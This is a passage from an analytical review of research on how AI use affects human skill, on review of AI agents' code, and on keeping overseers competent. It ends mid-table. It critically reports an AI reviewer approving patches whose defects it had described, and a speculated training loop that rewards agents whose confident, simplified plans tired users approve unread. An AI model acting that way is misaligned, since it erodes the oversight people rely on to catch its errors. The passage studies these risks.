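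The outages can't show whether agents became better at spotting bad suggestions, because agents received no suggestions during them. One discouraging sign is that the top agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

The results may not carry over to other call centres either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but didn't resolve more of the customers' problems. AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

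### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and professionals soon began to study with programs stronger than any human. Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the moves the program would have chosen.

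Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

Professionals normally play their official games without AI, so this is evidence about unassisted performance, and it covers about five years. But every professional could study the programs from about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The measure also rewards copying. A player who memorises an opening that a program often plays will score well even if she doesn't understand it, and a move that is new to human play may still have come from a program. Sooner or later, though, her opponent will play something she hasn't prepared for, and memorising won't help her then.

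### A chatbot and a tutor

In the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam results. Another group in that experiment used a tutoring version of the same model. The researchers had given it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and had told it to offer hints and not the answer. These students did 127% better in practice than the control group, who had practised without AI. In the exam, the two groups did about equally well.

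The tutoring version avoided most of the harm but produced no lasting gain, despite very high practice scores. It is unclear how much of the improvement over the plain chatbot came from withholding answers. The plain chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong, so some of its users may have learned less from studying bad solutions.

### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people in the United States. The researchers gave the AI the correct answers so that it wouldn't give people wrong ones. In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers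 removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The third experiment followed the same procedure with reading comprehension questions.

People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. The researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
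|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to study only people who could do basic fractions. But someone with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group.

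In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone without AI at the start. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed it before the final problems so that both groups lost an aid. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. This is the best of the three estimates, since the experiment was also the largest. Chance would produce a gap that big only about 2% of the time.

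The evidence that people gave up more after using AI is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24), although it was clearer in the other two. Skipping also doesn't account for the whole gap in scores. Of the problems people attempted in the second experiment, those who had used AI solved about 79% and the others about 83%.

This isn't skill decay in the usual sense, because a few minutes with a chatbot can't have made anyone forget how to do fractions. The control group had just solved 11 problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had solved hardly any, so part of the gap may be missed practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also change how long people think a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, but they didn't test this. People who had been getting answers from the AI for ten minutes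 may also have no longer seen much point in trying, since they would be paid the same anyway.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI.

| Experiment 2 | People | Solved at the end, without AI | Change from the opening test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 |
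| Had the AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | +11 |
| Never had the AI | 277 | 77% | +1 |

People chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Neither group in the last two rows had any help from the AI, yet those who turned it down scored 12 points higher at the end than the other group. They were probably keener or more able, even though the groups' scores on three easy opening problems didn't clearly differ. People who ask for hints may also be keener than people who ask for answers, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless.

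### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on what happens when people encounter something new at work. Engineers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not.

The 52 participants all used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked.

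They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code did, and finding errors. The researchers left out code-writing questions because they thought remembering exact syntax would matter less when AI can supply it.

Chance alone would produce a gap in scores this large only about 1% of the time. The gap's exact size is less certain, because Shen and Tamkin report it both as 17 percentage points and as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, though they hadn't planned to compare types of question.

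Recordings of participants' screens suggest a reason for this. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical participant with AI ran into one. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as not waiting for a function to finish, and people who made them had to work out how the library behaved. People using the assistant avoided most of this work, so they got less practice at debugging. If that is right, the people who most need to find errors in AI-written code will have had the least practice at it, which matters more as programmers move from writing code to reviewing agents' code.

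The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The assistant may still have saved time, because the 35-minute limit hides part of the difference. Four of the 26 people without AI hadn't finished the second task when time ran out, while everyone with AI had. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, largely because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints, which took away one of the assistant's advantages. Some people also spent as long as 11 minutes in total talking to the assistant.

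### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
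| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The control group scored 67%, so even the people who used the assistant most thoughtfully learned only about as much as people without it. The exception was a group of just two people, who scored 86%.

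The patterns aren't evidence that one way of using AI causes people to learn more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did in the fractions experiment, and someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask better questions about it. Someone who keeps asking the assistant to fix her code may be doing so because she is lost. Anthropic says in its account of the study that the analysis does not draw a causal link.

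Extra time alone doesn't seem to help. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but did no better on the quiz.

Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so its commercial interests could have affected the result. A finding that coding assistants stop people learning is awkward for the company to publish. But the study tested a competitor's model, as the critical blog post *Opinionated Read* points out, and Anthropic's account of the study recommends the "learning modes" that it and other AI companies offer. The researchers registered their plan and the quiz's marking scheme before the main experiment, and published their notes on the recordings, so outsiders can check much of the work.

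Another objection in the blog post is that a quiz a few minutes after the task measures what people remember, not whether they have learned to use the library. This is fair, and Anthropic accepts that the study doesn't settle whether the quiz predicts longer-term skill. The post's claim that the least experienced programmers got faster with AI and learned just as much is less convincing, because only four participants had under four years' coding experience, two in each group. More than half of all participants had at least seven years, so Anthropic's description of them as "mostly junior" is also rather puzzling.

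### What recruiters notice about themselves

Experiments this short can't show what happens to people who use AI every day at work. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about how they used AI to write job descriptions, sift applications and summarise interviews.

Several recruiters thought they were losing skills or failing to gain them. One had AI write her questions for applicants to technical jobs. She said she was "just reading from a prompter" and would know much more if someone had trained her in the technology. Another, with a year's experience, was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she wanted to always be able to do her job without it. Surati and colleagues found the problem was worst among junior recruiters. They call it deskilling, but "never-skilling" is a closer description for someone with only a year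 in the job.

Recruiters also checked the AI's work less carefully. A director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written scoring sheet for candidates without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was the one responsible.

A few had learned something. One recruiter used ChatGPT to write complicated spreadsheet formulas and explain why they failed, and said she could now use one of Excel's lookup functions by herself.

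These are people's impressions of their own skill, which nobody tested. The researchers asked about deskilling directly, which may have prompted some of the answers, and they interviewed only people who used generative AI in hiring. The interviews are useful mainly for showing how the habits from the experiments could develop in a real job. Some recruiters had targets to meet or employers who told them to use AI, and most of what the AI wrote was good enough to pass on.

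### Answers that can be used again

A support agent who gets a good suggestion for a customer who can't log in can use it again with the next customer who has the same problem, even when the tool isn't working. But knowing that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 doesn't help with the next fraction problem. To learn something lasting from that answer, the learner has to look at how the AI reached it, and most people in the fractions experiment had no reason to.

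This probably explains much of the difference between the support agents and the people solving fractions. It also fits the Go players, who can study a program's move and play it again when the same position comes up.

But people can reuse an answer without understanding it. The recruiter can ask every candidate the AI-written questions, but she may not be able to tell a good reply from a confident bad one. The support agents may also have learned which replies work without learning why. If so, they would do well during an outage but badly when a familiar complaint had an unfamiliar cause. The outage results don't show whether the agents understood the replies, which matters a great deal for oversight.

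### Whether the learner still makes an effort

The support agents and Go players also had much stronger incentives to think. An agent who sent a useless reply still had an unhappy customer to deal with. Managers gave agents weekly feedback and estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of their pay. Professional Go players make a living from winning. In contrast, Liu and colleagues paid people the same whatever they answered, and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told participants to work as fast as they could.

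These experiments may therefore overstate how readily people let AI think for them when they care about the result, but may be quite realistic about jobs where an employer counts finished tasks and nobody checks what the worker understood. For example, a junior programmer with a deadline is in much the same position as a participant told to hurry.

It is plausible but unproven that people learn less when AI spares them effort. In every study where people chose how to use the AI, including the Othello and logic-puzzle experiments, those who used it to avoid thinking did worse without it, but they may have been people who would have done worse anyway. The school experiment comes closest to a proper test because the researchers decided who got hints and who could get answers, but the two versions of the AI also differed in how often they were right.

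### How long, and how soon after

The studies also differ in how long people used AI and in when they had to do without it.

| Who | How long they used AI | When they worked without it | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | Years | In official games | Better than before |
| Support agents | Up to several months | During outages | Better than before |
| School students | Four class sessions | In an exam soon after practice | Worse with the chatbot, about the same with the tutor |
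| Engineers learning Trio | Up to 35 minutes | In a quiz straight afterwards | Worse |
| People solving fractions | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Worse |

The table doesn't show that AI harms people at first and helps them in the end, though the results appear to fit that pattern. The two studies with good results followed working professionals, most of whom already knew something about the job, and didn't assign AI at random. The other three randomised who got AI, so some of the pattern could come from the difference in methods.

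A test given immediately after a task can overstate or understate the harm to learning. An engineer who learned little about Trio in half an hour might pick it up in her first week of using it at work, in which case the quiz exaggerated the harm. But the harm would be greater than the quiz showed if the people who struggled through their errors remembered far more a month later. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still did worse later on, which makes it harder to dismiss the harm as something that wears off within the hour.

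The outages show what agents could do during a short break from a tool they otherwise used every day, but not what they would remember after a year without it. The accountants at AccComp found out what they had forgotten only when their software was permanently gone.

A better test would randomly assign new employees to work with or without AI for a year and then have both groups work without it. The test should also include some wrong AI answers, to see who notices them. None of these studies did this. An employer might be reluctant to try, because half of its new staff would spend the year without a tool that makes beginners about 30% more productive.

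## Reviewing the work of AI agents, 2025–2026

In most of the learning experiments, people asked an AI for one answer at a time, whereas an AI agent carries out a whole task. A programming agent might read the existing code, plan a change, edit a dozen files, run tests and fix what fails before a person looks at the result. That person usually reviews the work in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read and comment on before it becomes part of the shared code.

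Agents work quickly, so reviewers have more code to read, and they know less about how it was written. A human author can usually explain why she chose one approach over another, but a colleague who gave the task to an agent may not have followed what it did.

Errors can also enter at any step, and later steps may build on them. Anthropic (2025) reports in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* that the number of actions its programming agent, Claude Code, took between human inputs rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. If each action had a 1% chance of introducing an error that the agent didn't fix, about 10% of 10-action stretches would contain an error, compared with 18% of 20-action stretches, and the person would have twice as many actions to search. This calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice one early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it.

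### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

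AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and cautiously estimated a rise of 46%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

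| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and leave no comment, so some of the 245 may have been reviewed.

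The company's reviewers had too much to read, but they don't seem to have trusted code more because an AI wrote it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first but checked them in largely the same ways.

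AI can add to reviewers' work even when it is meant to help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024 in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at a code change if they could see AI-written fixes for it, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too.

Human review looks even thinner on the public code-sharing site GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the site got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in AI-related open-source projects reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such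 signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let through much more bad code. The share that merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality in any case, because reviewers decide what merges, and careless ones would raise it.

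The revert rate is more informative, but a revert happens only if a bad change gets past review, somebody notices the damage and traces it to that change, and the team undoes the change instead of patching it. The same low rate can therefore result from careful review or from damage that nobody notices.

| Invented example, per 1,000 pull requests | Defective | Review catches | Get through | Later reverted | Reverts |
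|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 60% | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Better code, worse review | 50 | 20% | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Same code, worse review, fewer defects traced | 100 | 20% | 80 | 12.5% | 10 |

In the second row, review has become much worse, but the code has improved enough to make up for it. In the third, twice as many defects get through review, but the reverts don't show the increase. This could happen if people who never read the code take longer to work out which change caused a problem, or prefer to have an agent patch the problem rather than revert the change.

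If review had dropped from catching 60% of defects to 20% and nothing else had changed, reverts in the example would have doubled. The revert rate stayed flat, so either review didn't get that much worse or something compensated for the decline, and the new AI reviewers are an obvious candidate. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they acknowledge that reverts miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

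A flat defect rate is also less reassuring when volume triples. If 40 defects per 1,000 pull requests still reach users, 124 will reach them when there are 3,100 pull requests.

### From doing to verifying

Workers outside software also describe a move towards checking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. They said they spent less effort finding information and producing drafts, and more verifying the information and making the drafts fit their purpose.

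People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. If confidence follows skill, a worker who loses skill may look less carefully for errors and recognise fewer of them.

That is speculative, because the researchers surveyed people only once and can't show which came first. People may also have had good reason to trust the AI on routine tasks that needed little thought. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and showed them examples of critical thinking before asking about their own. They relied on what people said about their thinking and didn't test whether anyone had missed an error.

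Anthropic's study of its own staff bears more directly on overseeing agents. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used its AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The other work they gave Claude needed supervision. Some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code.

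One security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that it took experience to see the problem. Another engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute. Someone else said junior colleagues asked questions less often, so those colleagues may be missing some of the teaching that would give them judgement like the security engineer's.

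The study shows that skilled people had this worry, but not that their skills had declined, since Anthropic didn't test them. In its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked employees for their names and asked them to recall how much they had used AI a year before. Employees who give their names to a company that sells the tool have some reason to play down its faults, so their doubts are more credible than their estimates that it made them 50% more productive. Anthropic's later experiment with an unfamiliar programming library also gives the worry some support, because the engineers who used AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

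### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" and extends the engineers' worry to everyone who supervises agents.

Some researchers argue that an AI agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its overseer can read them and keeps asking for permission, so the overseer begins to approve its requests without paying attention. The overseer also gets less practice at the work because the agent does it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

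Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers train and judge their systems partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training may favour agents that sound confident and present simplified plans. Such plans are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals will be even worse.

This position paper presents no new data, but it offers fairly good evidence that people stop looking closely at agents' work. It cites developers who find supervising agents numbing, and a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for loss of skill is weaker and comes partly from people who were not supervising agents. It includes reports from the cancer specialists who felt their intuition rusting, though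 nobody measured their planning ability, and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

Mitchell and colleagues infer the feedback loop and call it "potential". They cite research in which users preferred chatbots that flattered them, which makes the loop plausible, but they don't identify an agent that has changed in this way.

The slogan also conflates inattention, which a break may cure, with loss of skill. Overseeing an agent may not itself cause the harm. A person who closely reads code an agent wrote might learn from it, as the customer-support workers seem to have learned from their tool's suggestions.

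Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This is a good reply for an agent about to delete files or send money, but a weaker one for a pull request, which waits until somebody has time to read it.

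*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) puts 21.3% of its risk scenarios for workplace agents under "capability erosion", which includes workers' loss of skill and of the ability to oversee. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because an AI wrote 8,356 of the scenarios. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks from the American occupational database O*NET and asked it for up to five risks for each. They told it to consider how people interact with agents as well as technical failures.

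Forty-five workers then rated 450 of the scenarios from their own occupations and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. The researchers built their categories from the scenarios, 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from an exercise in which people tried to make agents go wrong. The 21.3% therefore mostly reflects how often a language model wrote about lost skill when asked to imagine risks. A firm could use the list to decide which risks to look out for, but not to estimate how likely they are.

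### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

The opposing view is that people's ability to find bugs by reading code matters less if automated tests and AI reviewers find more of them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many bugs AI reviewers find. From 98 open-source projects, they collected 1,000 pull requests that each contained a bug people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had spotted half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people found the other half later. The AI reviewers were not told that the pull requests contained bugs, and a bug counted as found if it was among a reviewer's top five findings.

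| Share of bugs caught | Best AI reviewer | Human reviewers | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people spotted in review | 79.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Bugs that people found only later | 64.2% | 0% | 64.2% |
| All | 71.9% | 50% | 82.1% |

People scored 50% because the test took half of its bugs from each source, so the figure doesn't measure how well they review. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The 64.2% matters most because those bugs had got past the human reviewers. The best model, Claude Opus 5, took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review. It caught 71.9% of all the bugs in the test, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%.

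The 82.1% figure depends on people finding the same bugs with an AI review in front of them as they found without one. People contribute only 10.2 percentage points of it, and some of that could be lost if they search less carefully, as the mammography readers may have done. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

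AI reviewers also did worse on private code, where a firm might most want to rely on them. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in larger changes, and AI-written changes were larger than the rest in the company that He and colleagues studied. Some AI reviewers accepted a misleading description of the change, as people also do.

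Yang and colleagues report that people were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. The way they built the test may explain part of this difference. Users will seldom report untidy code as a bug when a reviewer overlooks it, so the test will mostly contain the untidy code that reviewers caught. Users do report severe bugs that reviewers missed, so those misses end up in the test and make reviewers look worse at catching severe bugs.

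The test also didn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and somebody had to decide which were real. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real. It quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl. His project had fixed more than a hundred problems that AI tools found, but he said the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

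An AI reviewer may find a bug and still approve the patch. In one setting that *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested, a Claude model accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. Those 16 patches would count towards its catch rate, but a company that merges whatever the AI approves would still merge them.

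### Saying what the code should do

If AI reviewers keep improving, people may spend less time reading code and more time specifying what it should do and how to test it. In the terms of the older debate, they would keep the conception of the work and hand its execution to AI.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows why checking AI agents' work could still take skill. It used bugs that only someone familiar with a field's conventions would recognise. For example, one program required aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed both its flight-hour limit and its flight-cycle limit, when passing either should have been enough. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object to that code. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. These percentages mean little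 because there were only five bugs and an AI helped design the experiment, but the maintenance example is still useful. An engineer who knows the rule can write a test for each limit, and those tests will expose the mistake every time.

An agent can write tests too, but *Vibe Coding* reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but detect faults less well than tests that people write. If an agent misunderstands the maintenance rule and writes both the program and its test, the test will probably contain the same mistake and pass, so a person has to notice that it checks for the wrong thing.

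Specifying and testing may well replace much of the reading that reviewers do now, but they seem to depend on much the same skills as reviewing code. The programmers who left hidden defects unfixed when reviewing code had mostly checked the wrong thing. Engineers have so far learned what to test for largely by writing programs and finding out how they break. None of these studies tested whether someone who has always left that work to an agent can learn what to test for in another way.

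## Keeping overseers competent: law, practice and the firm's incentives, 2013–2026

If people learn what to check by doing the work themselves, an employer who wants competent overseers has to give them some work that the machine could do faster. Since 2013, regulators, doctors and firms have suggested several ways to arrange this. Controlled experiments with AI support one of them, making people decide before they see the machine's answer, but most of the others are only advice.

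### Flying by hand

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The FAA had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data. The alert was voluntary and set no minimum number of hours. Three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, which made it hard for the agency to tell whether airlines had followed the alert.

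An FAA rule from November 2013 required airlines to start training pilots in simulators by 2019 to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. The crew of Air France 447 had failed to handle roughly this situation.

Some indirect evidence supports the advice. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who had recently flown more by hand controlled the aircraft better. But pilots who are good at hand-flying may do more of it. The 747 pilots in the NASA simulator also had more trouble with navigation than with the controls, so flying by hand while the computer still navigates may exercise the skill that needs practice least. Crashes are too rare to show whether the advice has made flying safer.

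### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them on 199 people who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

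Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried the first of these designs on professionals in 2022. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI, and had some of them record their own findings first. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. For example, if an AI were right about 90 of 100 X-rays, and deciding first made a radiologist 10 percentage points less likely to accept any of its answers, she would on average reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones.

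Deciding first therefore seems to make people more independent of the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong. It took no extra time in Fogliato's experiment. It might still protect people's skill, because they keep doing the work, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test whether it does. Some employers have adopted a version of the rule anyway. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group article cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026).

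### Days without AI

A simpler remedy is to schedule some work without AI. Doctors have proposed AI-free sessions and a minimum number of cases that trainees must handle alone before getting access to AI. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries and found that 84% wanted AI-free training and 70% supported formal rules, such as a minimum number of procedures without AI.

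The survey shows that these rules would be popular, but not that they would work. Most of the specialists came from places where AI was still rare in their field, and the survey didn't ask how much longer they would let waiting lists get in exchange for the practice. Only 38% knew what automation bias was before the questionnaire defined it.

Doctors in the Polish and Yokohama colonoscopy studies kept doing some procedures without AI, so the studies accidentally tested AI-free practice. Unassisted detection did not fall in Yokohama, but it fell in Poland even though doctors there did 47% of their later procedures without AI. Neither study compared these doctors with others who always used AI, so the results don't settle whether AI-free days help.

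### The endoscopists' curriculum

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a training curriculum for AI with six recommendations, set out by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. Doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, understand the basics of how it works, and practise with approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and the opposite habit of ignoring a system after seeing it make a mistake, and they should not rely on AI alone. Hospitals should track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

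At least 90% of the panel agreed with each recommendation. The recommendations are expert opinion, because the panel found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally. Mori and colleagues say there is no established way to eliminate the biases they describe. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first, which is probably the most important question for never-skilling.

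The advice to track detection rates is sensible but hard to apply to one doctor. Pedersen and colleagues asked each doctor in their Norwegian trial to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. If a doctor's true detection rate stays at 28%, comparing 100 colonoscopies before with 100 afterwards will show a change of six points or more over a third of the time, just by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after. It could combine results from several doctors, but the average might then hide one doctor's decline. Mori and colleagues also suggest having doctors work without AI for a period to see what they can do alone, and withdrawing the AI if results get worse.

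### Simulated cases

The accounting firm Deloitte trains junior auditors on simulated cases, which could replace some of the practice they lose when AI does the routine checks. No trial seems to have compared auditors trained this way with others who learned on real accounts.

In 2011 William McGaghie and colleagues combined 14 studies and found that simulation with repeated, focused practice taught clinical skills better than traditional training. But a doctor learning to insert a tube practises a known technique, while an auditor has to notice something she wasn't told to expect. Simulated cases may teach her to spot only the errors their designers thought of. That may also be why rehearsing instrument failures didn't help the 747 pilots.

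One advantage of a simulated case over a real one is that the trainer knows where the errors are. An auditor who misses a real error may never find out. Airports use the same idea during ordinary work. Their software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether she spotted them. An employer could likewise plant errors in an AI's output and directly measure what share of them workers catch.

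### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires competent oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, score credit or decide who gets public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Agents that write ordinary software generally aren't classed as high-risk.

Article 14 requires a system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

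Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A bank would break this rule if it put an untrained clerk in charge of checking its credit scores, or a trained one who wasn't allowed to overrule them. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

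Neither article specifies how much competence an overseer needs, how to test it, or how to maintain it. If a deployer appointed an expert and let her skills fade for five years, it would be difficult to say when she stopped being competent enough.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, which moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

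| High-risk AI | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
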